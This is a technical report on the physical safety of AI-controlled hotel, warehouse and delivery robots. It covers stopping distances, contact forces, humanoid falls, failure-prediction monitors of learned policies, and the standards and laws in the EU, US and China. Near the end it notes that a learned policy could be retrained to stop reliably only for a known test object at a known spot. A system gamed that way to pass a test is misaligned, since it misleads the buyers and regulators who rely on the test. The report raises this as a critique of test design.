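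Wet tiles with a friction coefficient of 0.15 allow braking at only about 1.5 m/s², or 1.0 m/s² down a ramp that drops 1 m in 20 m. On the ramp, braking takes one second, which raises T to 1.2 s and S to 2.62 m. Pilz recommends using the highest of ten measurements of T, but ten measurements on dry carpet would not show how much longer the robot takes to stop on a wet ramp.

DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) gives a reach allowance of 1.2 m for a person who leans over a horizontal detection zone with an outstretched arm, and assumes 5 cm of position error in its worked examples. If both applied to the hotel robot, it would need almost 3.2 m even on the better floor. A sensor that detects smaller objects can reduce the reach allowance. In DGUV's example of a robot arm with a sensor above it, detecting objects 55 mm across instead of 70 mm reduces the allowance from 85 cm to 39 cm.

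DGUV also reports a mixed-reality experiment with 20 people that confirmed 1.6 m/s as a walking speed. But the standard covers only people aged 14 or older, and CSA Group's *ISO 13855:2010* states that the 2010 edition excludes running, jumping and falling. A child running at 3 m/s would increase the distance the hotel robot needs from 1.92 m to 3.13 m.

### A narrow corridor

Driving more slowly shortens the distance considerably:

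| Robot speed | Braking at 1.5 m/s² | Braking at 1.0 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1.92 m | 2.62 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.04 m | 1.35 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.73 m | 0.91 m |

Suppose the corridor is 1.5 m wide, and the robot and a guest each take up 50 cm. They can pass with at most 50 cm between them, so the robot cannot keep any of these distances while driving past. It has to pull over to the wall, stop while the oncoming guest is still 1.92 m away, and wait.

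Doors are harder because a guest may step out only 50 cm ahead of the robot. To keep to the formula, the robot would have to pass every door at 0.14 m/s, and at that speed it would take nearly five minutes to cover 40 m. At 1.0 m/s, it would hit the guest even if the guest stood still after stepping out. The impact speed would be about 0.3 m/s if the robot can brake at 1.5 m/s², and about 0.6 m/s if it can brake only at 1.0 m/s².

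A hotel therefore also needs *power and force limiting*, which accepts that contact may happen and limits how hard it is. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy on machine safety, the standard for industrial robot systems now includes both methods. The limits depend on the part of the body. As a first estimate, the peak force in a collision is

F = v √(mk)

where v is the speed at impact, k the combined stiffness of the robot's bumper and the person's body, and m the effective mass, which is 33 kg for a 60 kg robot and a 75 kg guest who is free to move. With an illustrative stiffness of 10,000 N/m, the force is about 580 N at 1.0 m/s and 170 N at 0.3 m/s. A bumper that makes the contact four times softer halves both figures. A guest with their back to the wall can't move away, so the force is higher and may continue after the impact.

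Force limits matter even more for the arm, which works about a metre above the floor, out of reach of the scanner's beam. The safety controller can limit the arm's speed and stop it when a joint meets unexpected resistance. Pressure needs a separate check because it also depends on the contact area. A push of 100 N spread over 10 cm² of padded gripper produces 10 N/cm², but through the 1 cm² corner of a tray it produces 100 N/cm². A test with an empty gripper doesn't show that the arm is safe when carrying a tray.

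### What the protection misses

A flat scanner detects only what crosses its beam. DGUV describes a test in which 41 of 43 schoolchildren aged 14 or older crawled under a detection zone 300 mm above the floor. Most could also get under at 250 mm, but only one child could at 200 mm. A guest who has fallen may also lie entirely below a beam at 300 mm. Lowering the beam helps, but it may then hit door thresholds and the tops of ramps and stop the robot needlessly. The beam also misses things above it, such as the edge of a table, a wheelchair's tray or a child's hand reaching for the robot's arm.

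A scanner with a horizontal beam detects no obstacle at the top of a staircase, so it registers the drop as free space. The robot needs a sensor pointed at the floor, or the hotel needs a physical barrier. A forbidden zone on the robot's map is weaker protection because it fails if the robot miscalculates its position.

Like the navigation scanner, a safety-rated scanner can miss a clean glass door. Sensors that use sound could help, because glass reflects sound well. All About Industries reports that Sonair now has a safety-certified ultrasonic sensor that covers a volume rather than a flat plane, though flat laser scanners still dominate.

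The separation formula also doesn't cover what the robot carries. ISO (2024) excludes ejected materials, mechanical failures and falls under gravity from its scope. A robot can stop at the right distance and still drop a bottle on a guest's foot. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* describes a 2018 accident in which a robot at a New Jersey warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. According to the article, the robot did what its designers intended, but its safety system didn't account for what it was carrying.

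A robot can cause harm by stopping. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) makes this point in *Physical AI Safety* about robots that lose permission to act partway through a task, and recommends approving in advance how the robot should end each action. Testers then withdraw permission at random moments and check whether the robot follows the plan. The hotel robot's plan might be to move out of the lift doorway before halting, if nobody is in the way, and to lower a bottle before its arm goes limp.

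Braking harder shortens the required separation distance but can topple the load. A bottle with a base 7 cm wide and its centre of mass 12 cm up tips over when the robot brakes at about 2.9 m/s², but on dry tiles the robot can brake at almost 6 m/s². The brakes can also keep a person trapped. On robots from the Danish maker MiR, the emergency stop cuts the power and engages spring-loaded brakes, according to MiR's *Safety functions overview*. If a robot with such brakes pins a guest to a wall, a bystander may be unable to push it away, so staff need to know how to release the brakes.

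### Robots that fall when they stop

Cutting the power makes a two-legged robot fall, and locking its joints doesn't prevent this. According to *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a project at the German university RPTU, sudden braking turns a humanoid into a standing pendulum that topples uncontrollably.

The average humanoid in a database of current models is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, and nearly all the models have hard shells, according to Prather and Keller's *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (2025). If the average robot's centre of mass is 90 cm up, a fall releases up to 580 joules, about 19 times the energy of the hotel robot at full speed. If it stayed rigid as it toppled, its head would hit the floor at almost 7 m/s, and it could land on anyone within 1.6 m. Prather and Keller warn that a falling humanoid could trap a toddler or an elderly person, and that most robot standards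 assume machines that cannot fall over in this way.

Agility's Digit uses a *category 1 stop*, which keeps power on the motors until the robot has stopped and then removes it. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes this as a way to stop without falling. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit also has a safety controller that meets performance level d.

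A robot could use that powered time to crouch or sit. Halving the height of its centre of mass halves the energy of a later fall. But crouching takes time, which increases the separation distance needed. If the robot takes 0.2 s to react and 1.5 s to crouch, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 2.7 m before it is down. Any movement of the robot towards the person adds to that distance.

A crouch also makes the protection less independent of the policy. A wheeled robot's brakes work no matter what the policy does, but a humanoid can crouch only if something keeps it balanced. If a learned controller does the balancing, the safety function depends on the software it is supposed to protect people from. A simpler controller that engineers can verify might take over for the stop, but it would have to stabilise the robot from whatever posture the policy left it in. The robot also needs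 enough battery in reserve to finish the movement.

Synapticon, which makes motor drives, describes active damping that keeps a humanoid upright instead of switching it off. The same product has a "Safe Guided Falling" function to prevent uncontrolled tipping, and its platform meets requirements up to level e, according to All About Industries. A level e rating would show that the function rarely fails to operate, but the robot could still land on a child, because it can direct its fall only within about its own height. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues for several graded responses, so that a robot rarely needs the most abrupt stop.

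Before Digit 5 was unveiled, Agility's Wise told Tech Briefs that "zero" humanoids were safe enough to work with people without separation. Agility now promises to change that. A buyer could ask how often the robot falls, with and without a load, when someone triggers the stop at random points in its stride. Three hundred stops without a fall would support an upper limit of about 1% on the share of stops that cause a fall.

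### The dispute over AI in safety functions

EHS Today's article argues that AI should never decide whether a robot stops for a worker. Nobody fully understands how a learned system will behave in every situation, so the protection has to follow fixed rules that engineers can check and has to work even when the navigation software is wrong. The article also compares a robot's errors to a chatbot's invented facts, but this analogy is loose and doesn't measure how often a person detector fails. The argument about checking is stronger, because engineers calculate a performance level starting from the known failure rates of parts, and a neural network has no equivalent figure for failing to recognise a child under a blanket.

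The opposing case is that fixed rules don't distinguish a person from a suitcase. A robot with a flat scanner stops for both, which makes it nearly useless in a cluttered lobby, and the scanner may miss a guest on the floor. Needless stops are also a risk because, as DGUV notes, they tempt people to disable or bypass the protection. NVIDIA calls AI-driven safety "the key" in announcing its safety platform, Halos for Robotics, and reports that Agility is building Halos into Digit's system for detecting people. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a camera-based prototype from two German research institutes that distinguishes people from other objects and, they say, surpasses light barriers. A product launch and a prototype show that developers take the idea seriously, but they are weak evidence of how rarely such a system misses someone in a workplace.

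The bear-repellent accident fits neither side neatly. No AI error caused it, and a fixed safety function did not prevent it.

The evidence a learned detector needs depends on what it is allowed to do. Suppose it replaces the scanner, and each robot meets ten people an hour. To stay below one miss in a million hours, the upper limit for level d, it must miss fewer than 1 person in 10 million. Showing this by trials alone would take 30 million encounters without a miss, or 41 years of the hotel fleet's work.

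If the detector can only add stops, the scanner still protects everyone it protected before. In the earlier calculation, collisions with guests the scanner could not detect happened once every four to five years. A camera system that detects 99% of those guests would lengthen that interval to more than 400 years. About 300 independent trials without a miss would support the 99% figure, provided they used dummies lying down, sitting and half hidden, in the hotel's own lighting. Hotels should prefer this arrangement because it gets much of the benefit of AI and needs only modest evidence to show it is safe.

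It doesn't reduce needless stops, though, and reducing them is much of what the supporters of AI want. To do that, the detector must be able to cancel a stop when it classifies an obstacle as a suitcase, but then anyone it mistakes for a suitcase loses the scanner's protection too. A compromise is to let the detector raise the robot's speed near objects it recognises, but never let it shrink the field in which the scanner stops the robot.

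### Detectors of coming failure

A learned detector can also predict that the policy is about to fail. It computes a score at each step, often from the activity inside the policy's own network, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. In some versions, the score measures how much the current situation differs from the training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a common way to set the threshold. The developer records the highest score in each of a set of successful runs and picks the value that 90% of them stay below. If conditions stay the same, about 10% of later successful runs should then raise a false alarm.

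In practice, conditions change. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested detectors on simulated arms and aimed for false alarms in 5% of successful runs. A learned detector that read the policy's internal activity raised false alarms in 26.5% of them, while a simple rule that counted how long the gripper had barely moved did so in about 7%. The rule caught 87.9% of one policy's failures but only 51.9% of another's.

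Many of the alarms came too late. For the policy with the higher detection rate, the simple rule raised its alarm at step 133 of 220 on average. In about half of that policy's failures, neither carrying on nor a scripted recovery had a good chance of success at any point the researchers checked. In the rest, the last point at which either had a good chance was typically around step 64.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated when stopping a robot and starting again saves time. Even a detector that caught every failure would save time only if it raised false alarms in at most 2.0–3.3% of successful runs. But they counted only lost time, and every failure in their data was a robot that ran out of time. If a stop might prevent a broken wrist, a hotel should tolerate many more false alarms.

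Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tried to get earlier alarms by training a detector only on the part of each failed run before the failure. Their method also looks for a threshold that limits both missed failures and false alarms. It found none in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated test set-ups, depending on the target, but the developer then at least knows not to rely on the detector. Where it found one, both limits held on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40–86% of cases.

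The results on a real robot were much weaker. Podolinsky and colleagues measured the share of failures the detector caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. The detector scored 47.6% on familiar tasks and 25.8% on unfamiliar ones. Raising alarms at random at the start of each run would score 20%, so the detector was barely better than chance on unfamiliar tasks. It still scored slightly higher than the other detectors in that test.

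Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 2% of the hotel's 600 daily deliveries fail, and a detector flags 80% of the failures and 10% of the successes. It would raise about 10 correct alarms and 59 false ones a day. It would also miss some dangerous behaviour, because it predicts failed tasks, and a robot can brush past a child and still complete its delivery.

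These detectors are too unreliable to serve as safety functions, but they can help decide when the robot should slow down or call for help. Podolinsky and colleagues' detector takes about a tenth of a millisecond per step, so computing time is no obstacle. The hotel robot could respond to an alarm by slowing to 0.3 m/s and sending its camera view to a member of staff. Halting on the spot would be a poor choice, because 59 needless halts a day would leave robots standing in corridors and lift doorways.

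## Finding which standards and laws apply and what they leave out

The performance levels and separation distances behind a protective stop come from published standards. A buyer has to work out which standards a particular robot should meet, because two robots with identical hardware can fall under different ones.

A standard is a technical document that a committee of experts agrees on, and following it is voluntary unless a law, a contract or an insurer requires it. The European Union (EU) lists some standards as *harmonised standards* for a particular law. If a maker follows one, the authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements of that law that the standard covers. In the United States, a workplace inspector can use an industry standard as evidence that an employer should have known about a hazard.

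### What the robot is, where it works and who is there

The buyer has to establish what kind of machine the robot is, where it works and whether the public is present. The last often matters most. ISO, the international standards body, defines an industrial environment in its draft standard for self-balancing robots as "a workplace where the public is excluded or restricted from access". Under this definition, whether a workplace is industrial depends on who may enter, regardless of the work done there.

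By this definition, a hotel's basement laundry is an industrial environment if guests can't enter it, but a guest corridor is not. A robot that takes towels from the laundry to a guest's room therefore comes under a different group of standards when it leaves the lift. The developer should design the whole robot for the corridor, where it meets untrained people. *ISO/WD 25874.2*, a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), gives the scope of a draft on requirements common to industrial and service robots. It in effect allows service robots to be used around anyone, including people "of any age or ability".

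The word "restricted" is open to interpretation. A warehouse that escorts a few visitors round each month still restricts access, while a wholesale store whose customers walk the aisles does not. A parcel depot with a collection counter could be classed either way. Because a small child can walk past a "staff only" sign, the depot's operator should look at who actually comes within the robot's reach.

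The table lists the main standards for each setting. The last column shows whether each standard's scope includes testing how a trained policy behaves, as opposed to testing the machine and its safety functions.

| Setting and robot | Standard | Status in late 2026 | Tests learned behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, fixed arm | ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Published 2025 | No |
| Warehouse, driverless truck or cart | ISO 3691-4 | Published | No |
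| Warehouse, mobile robot (US) | ANSI/A3 R15.08, parts 1 to 3 | Complete since September 2026 | No |
| Warehouse, mobile robot (international) | ISO 26058-1 | Working draft at last listing | None in draft scope |
| Warehouse, two-legged or other self-balancing robot | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft at last listing | None in draft scope |
| Hotel or restaurant, service robot | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition; revision in final draft at last listing | None in revised scope |
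| Hotel or restaurant, service robot (US and Canada) | UL 3300 | Published | No dedicated test |
| Hotel or restaurant, company running the service | ISO 31101 | Published 2023 | No, covers management |
| Pavement, delivery robot | State and city rules | Vary by place | Rarely before a permit |

The listings for the ISO drafts date from mid-2026, so a buyer should check whether the drafts have reached a later stage before signing a contract. ISO gives each project a stage code. Codes in the 20s mean a working group is writing the draft, those in the 30s mean the committee is reviewing it, those in the 40s mean national standards bodies are commenting and voting, those in the 50s mean the text is going through final approval, and 60 means publication. Drafts can still change a great deal at the working stage but usually change little by the final one.

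### Warehouses

ISO 10218 covers industrial robot arms. Part 1 is for the robot and part 2 for the complete installation, including its fences, grippers and sensors. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, such as automated forklifts and carts. Neither is enough for an arm mounted on a moving cart. The British trade association MTA points out in a notice that ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility. An arm that is safe when bolted to the floor can, once mounted on a cart, reach beyond the area the cart's scanner protects, or tip the cart over when it lifts a crate at full stretch.

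The American R15.08 series treats the cart and the arm as one machine. Part 1 is for makers and part 2 is for the companies that install the robots. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that part 3 covers the responsibilities of users in daily operation. These responsibilities matter because a warehouse can undo a maker's safety work by putting a rack where the robot needs room to stop, or by letting staff turn off a scanner that stops the robot too often.

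The international counterpart to R15.08, ISO 26058-1, was still a working draft in mid-2026. According to ISO, it leaves driverless trucks to ISO 3691-4 and self-balancing robots to ISO 25785-1. Until the draft becomes a standard, a warehouse outside the United States can use R15.08 as a guide or specify it in a contract.

ISO 25785-1 is being written for robots that could become unstable without power, including two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots. According to MTA's notice, when the project was proposed in 2025, no ISO standard for these robots existed or was in development. ISO 3691-4 excludes them, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial workplaces. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That suggests publication in mid-2028, but Agility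 expects to ship its cage-free Digit 5 in 2027. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* shows that the text is also planned as a European standard.

Even when it is finished, part 1 won't cover every humanoid in a warehouse, because it excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. IFR noted that current humanoid applications often require remote operation, so some of today's machines may be outside the scope, even though their falls are just as dangerous. A second part will cover installing these robots for a particular job.

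### Hotels and restaurants

The main international standard for the hotel robot is ISO 13482. DIN's *Robotics* shows that the title of the 2014 edition refers to "personal care robots", a term that doesn't fit a robot that carries towels very well. The revision is for service robots in general. ISO says it covers both personal and commercial uses, considers the conditions for physical contact between robots and people, and adds information on functional safety, the reliability of safety functions.

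The revision has been slow. DIN gives November 2021 as the start of the project, and ISO registered the final draft on 24 July 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/FDIS 13482*. The draft was still in the approval phase in mid-2026. iTeh's *Robotics* lists a publication date of 22 March 2026 for the European version but gives its status as "not published". A hotel buying robots now should ask the maker to assess them against both the 2014 edition and the final draft, because the draft fits the hotel's use better and the maker will probably need to meet the new edition soon.

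UL 3300 is a standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots in the United States and Canada. A certificate is useful evidence about the machine, but a hotel should ask which version of the robot's policy was running during any tests that involved movement, and whether the maker has changed it since.

ISO 31101 applies to the company that provides a service with robots, which could be the hotel itself. It sets requirements for a safety management system, which is how the company assigns responsibilities, trains staff and responds to incidents. Of the standards in the table, it comes closest to covering the situation of the receptionist who has to free a guest's luggage from a robot in a lift doorway at night. In early 2026, BSMI's *Standards Gazette* (2026) invited comments on a Taiwanese draft on the same subject.

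Finding a standard for a humanoid in a hotel is harder. ISO 25785-1 excludes it because guests are present, and refers to ISO 13482 for robots outside industry. But most robot standards are written for machines that cannot fall over, so the hotel would have a standard that nominally applies but no widely accepted test of how often the robot falls or whom it might land on. Prather and Keller say humanoids need an accepted safety standard before anyone deploys them around the public or untrained people.

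### Pavements

The draft revision of ISO 13482 contains no requirements for service robots taking part in road traffic, according to iTeh. A delivery robot takes part in traffic whenever it crosses a street, and the injuries in Tallinn happened at a crossing. States and cities fill some of this gap with very different rules.

Pennsylvania's 2020 law allowed delivery robots weighing up to 550 pounds (249 kg) without their cargo to travel at 12 miles per hour in pedestrian areas. Washington State's 2019 law set the limits at 120 pounds (54 kg) and 6 miles per hour. At these limits, an empty robot carries about

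½ × 249 kg × (5.4 m/s)² ≈ 3,600 joules in Pennsylvania

½ × 54 kg × (2.7 m/s)² ≈ 200 joules in Washington

The Pennsylvania robot has 18 times as much energy as the Washington one and about 120 times as much as the hotel robot at full speed. A maker could meet both laws with a small robot, but evidence from Washington would be of little use in judging the heaviest machines that Pennsylvania allowed.

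San Francisco took a third approach in 2017. Its ordinance required a permit for testing, limited robots to 3 miles per hour, kept a human operator within 30 feet and capped the number in the city at nine. The small fleet and nearby operator reduce the number of people at risk while the robots' behaviour is still unknown, but they also make it slow to collect evidence. Supporting a claim of less than one injury per million hours requires 3 million hours without injury, and nine robots working ten hours a day would need about 91 years to reach that total.

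Pennsylvania and Washington both required at least $100,000 of liability insurance, but the cost of a single serious injury could exceed that. Washington also required operators to report injuries to the police within 48 hours. Such reports could help fill the gap in the accident record, especially if operators also reported how many hours their robots operated.

Under existing traffic rules, a robot that has to obey signals breaks the law if it enters a crossing on red, whether an engineer programmed the error or training produced it. These rules specify what the robot must do, but not what evidence a company needs before putting it on the street. Local rules may also cover matters unrelated to collisions, such as job losses. Occupational Health & Safety's *San Mateo County Advances Worker Protections for Autonomous Robots* (2026) describes a measure under which businesses must choose among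 three remedies for workers displaced by robots.

### European law and robots that learn

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. The date applies to each machine placed on the market, not to each model. If a supplier places ten of a hotel's 20 robots on the market in December 2026 and the other ten in February 2027, the two batches fall under different laws even if their software is identical.

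The Regulation requires makers to assess risks and meet a list of essential health and safety requirements, several of which concern robots with "self-evolving" behaviour or some autonomy. The robot must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Software that performs safety functions must record data on its safety decisions, and these records must be kept for a year. Makers must also enable a log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, and this log must be kept for five years.

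A maker can usually assess its own machine, but an outside body must assess any safety component that has fully or partially self-evolving behaviour, uses machine learning and ensures a safety function. The same applies when such a system is built into a machine, although the outside body then assesses only that system.

People disagree about what "self-evolving" includes. On a narrow reading, it covers only systems that keep learning after they are sold. Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance website, argues that it also covers systems that learned only during training, because the risk comes from behaviour nobody programmed, whenever it was learned. The narrow reading would exempt most robots that work with fixed networks. The broad reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but "evolving" is a strange word for a network that no longer changes. Until the authorities or a court settle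 the question, a maker with a learned safety function should plan for an outside assessment.

Industry groups raised the same uncertainty in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (September 2025), warning that readers may interpret and apply some requirements differently. According to IBF, industry wanted the AI provisions delayed by at least 24 months. The EU instead kept the Regulation's starting date and changed how it fits together with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

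The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, removes most of the AI Act's direct duties for machinery. Under the original plan, a robot with a high-risk AI system would have had to meet both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation in full. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these requirements will apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists the parts of the AI Act that they must reflect, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

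Ståhl and Romani, of the European Trade Union Confederation, call the wait a "two-year limbo". In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), they imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The forklift gives no warning, and there is no record from which the driver or a safety representative could find the cause.

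Their criticism is partly right. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for all products to 2 August 2028, so machinery would have waited until then even under the Act. But taking machinery out of the Act does add a risk, because machinery now depends on the Commission finishing a separate set of rules on time. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation's recording requirement should prevent the complete lack of data in the forklift example, if the braking system counts as safety software. However, the regulation makes these records available to the authorities on request, so a safety representative may still not see them.

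The French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP stresses that the essential requirements bind makers in the meantime. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) adds that no harmonised standard under the Regulation yet deals with AI. Makers may instead rely on suitable harmonised standards written for the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to avoid liability by basing their risk assessments on current technical standards and taking account of the state of science and technology. For makers of robots with learned behaviour, this could reasonably include the published evidence that simulators miss safety violations.

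### Why the hotel robot's policy may escape the AI rules

The AI Act's amended definition of a safety component, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety. It excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or service efficiency, unless a failure would endanger someone. The hotel robot's steering policy could steer it into a guest, so the policy probably meets the definition even though the robot's job is to deliver towels.

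The policy is high-risk only if the product also needs an outside assessment under its own law. The hotel robot may not need one, because a laser scanner and a controller with fixed rules perform its safety function without machine learning. On this reading, the maker can assess the robot without an outside body, and the AI requirements due in 2028 won't apply to the policy that decides how close the robot drives to a child.

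Suppose the developer then adds a learned camera system that stops the robot for guests lying below the scanner's beam. This can only add protection, but it may count as machine learning that ensures a safety function, and so require an outside assessment. A maker could avoid the cost of that assessment by leaving the camera system out, so the rules as they stand may discourage a cheap safety improvement. Lawyers may argue that an extra stop beyond the required protection doesn't "ensure" the safety function, and the coming rules could make this clear.

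The general requirements still apply, so the maker has to include the policy's possible mistakes in the risk assessment and reduce the risks, whether or not the policy is high-risk. But the hotel loses an independent check that the maker did this well.

The Omnibus also lets EU countries allow developers to test high-risk AI in machinery under real conditions before sale. A country that allows this must set up a framework, and the developer must agree a test plan with the authorities. Because each country decides, a developer may be able to run a trial in one country but not in another.

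### Workplace duties in the United States

The *general duty clause* of the US workplace safety law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA has no regulation specifically for robots, but its rules on guarding machines and isolating their power before repairs also apply to robots. In the case of the worker whose leg an automated vehicle broke during a repair, the important question is how the employer controlled the second vehicle, regardless of whether a trained policy or a fixed program steered it.

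These duties protect employees. An injured hotel guest would usually have to rely on state liability law, under which a court decides after the accident whether the hotel or the maker took reasonable care. The hotel's test records and the standards it followed could become evidence.

The US government is still gathering information about humanoid robots. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which does research but doesn't make workplace regulations, has published a notice with eight questions about them and set a deadline of 22 February 2027 for answers. One question is which tests or measures would show how safe the robots are under realistic working conditions. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the notice proposes no new rules. NIOSH is asking because experience with fixed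 industrial robots and other established types may not be enough to fully answer the questions about humanoids.

A security rule may affect buyers sooner. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made advanced robots to its list of technologies that pose an unacceptable security risk. Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026) explains that new models can't get the authorisation usually needed to import or sell them in the United States. The rule doesn't concern collisions or falls, but if it forces a hotel group to change suppliers, the group would have to collect much of its safety evidence again, because the new robot would have different hardware and a different trained policy.

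### Mandatory standards in China

China has moved quickly on standards for humanoids, but mandatory standards are at a very early stage. TechNode's *China releases first national standard framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026) describes the national framework released in February, which covers the robots' whole life cycle, including safety and ethics. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that in August the industry ministry, MIIT, proposed writing at least 100 key standards by 2028, including methods for testing and grading what humanoids can do.

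On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed nine projects for mandatory national standards, including one on the electrical safety of humanoid robots. Its notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), allows comments until 9 December. The consultation is about whether to start the projects, so makers have no new safety requirements to meet yet.

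The news agency Xinhua reports that the nine also include mechanical safety and ethical design. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) describes the ethics proposal in most detail. It would require humanoids to keep reminding people that they are robots, ask the user to confirm before intimate physical contact, and carry a unique code that nobody can alter. A permanent code would help investigators connect an accident to a particular machine, but they would also need to know which policy version it was running, because an update can change how the same robot behaves.

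Deployment is going ahead before these standards are ready. Xinhua reports that a government initiative launched in June aims to be able to deploy humanoids at a scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026. IFR counted only about 7,000 full-size humanoids for 2025.

### How far standards lag behind robots

Sárosi found that the adaptation of key safety standards trails the technology "in current research". This could mean that committees are slow to update the standards or that researchers are slow to use them. Because Sárosi reviewed research papers, the finding is better evidence for the second.

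The lag between robots and their standards varies a great deal. It is short for fixed arms, whose main standard dates from 2025, and for American warehouse robots, whose series gained its last part in September 2026. The lag is longer for hotels. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 is twelve years old, and its revision had taken more than four and a half years by mid-2026. Two-legged robots were moving totes in a working warehouse before ISO had finished any standard for them.

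In 2023, the EU adopted the Machinery Regulation, which includes requirements for self-evolving systems. The technical standards that would help makers meet these requirements don't exist yet, so makers have no agreed way to show that they have fulfilled their legal duty.

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, describes how AI can be used in safety functions and how conventional safety functions can protect people from equipment that AI controls. The hotel robot is an example of the second arrangement, because its scanner protects people while the policy controls the robot. A technical report gives information but sets no requirements, so a maker can't be certified to it. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission have been developing a more formal specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

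### Questions that the rules leave open

None of the robot standards in the table specifies how well a simulator must predict real behaviour before its results count as evidence. A maker could present 100,000 simulated deliveries without a close pass as evidence of safety, even if the simulator missed violations that were common on the real robot, as ManiGuard's did. The EU's 2022 rules for automated vehicles require makers that use simulation in the approval process to show that it is credible, partly by comparing it with physical tests. A similar rule for robots could require makers to compare violation rates as well as success rates.

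The rules also leave unclear how much testing a maker must repeat after an update. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a *substantial modification* takes on the maker's legal duties. This is a change that the original maker didn't foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires new protective measures. The definition suits changes such as fitting a longer arm, but it is hard to apply to a policy that the developer retrains every month, because the developer planned the update and doesn't know whether it has increased a risk until someone tests it. The version log doesn't solve this because it covers only safety software, which may not include the steering policy.

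Another gap is which people a test must include. The formula for separation distances covers people aged 14 or older, but service robots meet people of any age. The published scopes of the drafts don't list the bodies and postures a robot must detect, such as a crawling child, a guest in a wheelchair or a cleaner lying under a sink. Prather and Keller name interaction with diverse populations as one of three main gaps for humanoids, along with classifying the robots and testing their stability. Car safety testers already use standard adult and child dummies, so standard test figures for robots should be feasible.

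Standards bodies have reasons for moving cautiously. Novanta explains that the group drafting ISO 25785-1 has no earlier standard for these robots to build on. Because AI-driven control is changing quickly, the group aims to define safety outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them, rather than set overly prescriptive requirements. The IEEE study group that Prather led worries that makers could face conflicting requirements if several organisations write tests before they agree on how to classify humanoids. It suggests that ASTM lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety limits.

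These are good reasons not to prescribe a type of neural network or a training method, since either could be out of date before the standard appears. They are weaker reasons for leaving out tests of behaviour. A limit on how often a robot comes within 30 cm of a person is a safety outcome, and a maker can meet it with any design. Choosing the limit is harder, because one that is too strict would keep useful robots out, one that is too loose would allow dangerous robots to be certified, and committees have little data from real workplaces to help them decide.

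A hotel group can specify in its purchase contract a maximum violation rate, the people and postures to test, and the trials to repeat after each update, without waiting for a standards committee to choose them. A small hotel has less bargaining power and may have to accept the maker's own tests, which is a good argument for a common standard.

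## Testing at the site and opening to people in stages

None of the robot standards limits how often a trained policy may come too close to a person, so the developer and the buyer must put together their own tests. Published methods cover braking, stability and contact force fairly well but offer much less on children, blinded sensors or misleading instructions, so the tests below for the invented hotel fleet are proposals.

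### Published test methods

The *Standard Test Method for Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* (2017), from the American standards organisation ASTM, is the closest published test to a child appearing in a doorway. It builds on experiments at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A tester pushes a cylinder 70 mm across and 400 mm tall, about the size of a lower leg, into the path of a moving vehicle. A light beam detects when the cylinder enters the path, and a fixed camera films the vehicle against a floor grid marked every 5 cm. The vehicle runs at half its rated speed and at full speed.

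The method measures how much the vehicle slows down but not whether its load stays on. It allows for contact if the cylinder appears too late. Whoever programs or trains the vehicle can also do practice runs before the test. These are harmless with a fixed braking rule, but a developer could retrain a learned policy until it stops reliably for that cylinder at that spot.

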